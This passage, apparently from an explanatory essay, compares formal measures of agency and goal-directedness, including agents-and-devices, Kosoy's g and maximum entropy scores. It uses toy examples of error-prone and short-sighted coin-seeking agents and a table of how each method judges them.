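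Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well the observer's model fits the system. Orseau and colleagues already accept this, since they call their probability subjective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. Relative measurements can still be right or wrong. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but it is a matter of fact once the observer has chosen. Similarly, two observers who agree on the variables, the class of utility functions and the model of mistakes will calculate the same score for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that the measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

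### Agents that plan badly

The methods tolerate random mistakes well. Suppose an agent on the balloon grid picks the best of four options in eight of its ten moves. Averaged over all error rates, the agent model gives this sequence a probability of about 1 in 4,500, while a model of random movement gives it less than 1 in a million. A chess player who sometimes blunders can still have a high g by Kosoy's definition, as long as no simple program does as well.

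Systematic mistakes are different. Suppose an agent wants coins but is as short-sighted as the greedy planner, so in all ten trials it takes one coin now over ten at the next step. An observer who tests whether the agent is trying to maximise its total coins gets the following results.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Any planner allowed | The hypothesis fits, but so does every other |
| Optimal planner assumed | The hypothesis is false |
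| Agents and devices | A probability of 1/2 that it is an agent |
| Goal-directed intelligence | No positive g |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | 0.69 per choice, the same as for always waiting |

The result for agents and devices assumes that coins are the only possible goal and that the situation looks the same to a device each time. An agent with an unknown error rate then makes ten identical choices with probability 1/11, whether all of them are right or all are wrong. The probability is the same for a device with an unknown habit, so the choices don't help the observer tell the two apart. Kosoy's definition gives no positive g because a trivial policy does at least as well. The maximum entropy score shows that coins help predict the agent, but it would be the same for an agent that hated coins.

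The observer could learn more by offering one coin and ten coins at the same time. The short-sighted agent would take ten, and an agent that hated coins would take one. But a short-sighted planner that hates coins and always picks the worst option by its own utility function would also take ten. To rule out this planner, the observer has to assume that the agent is at least trying to get what it wants.
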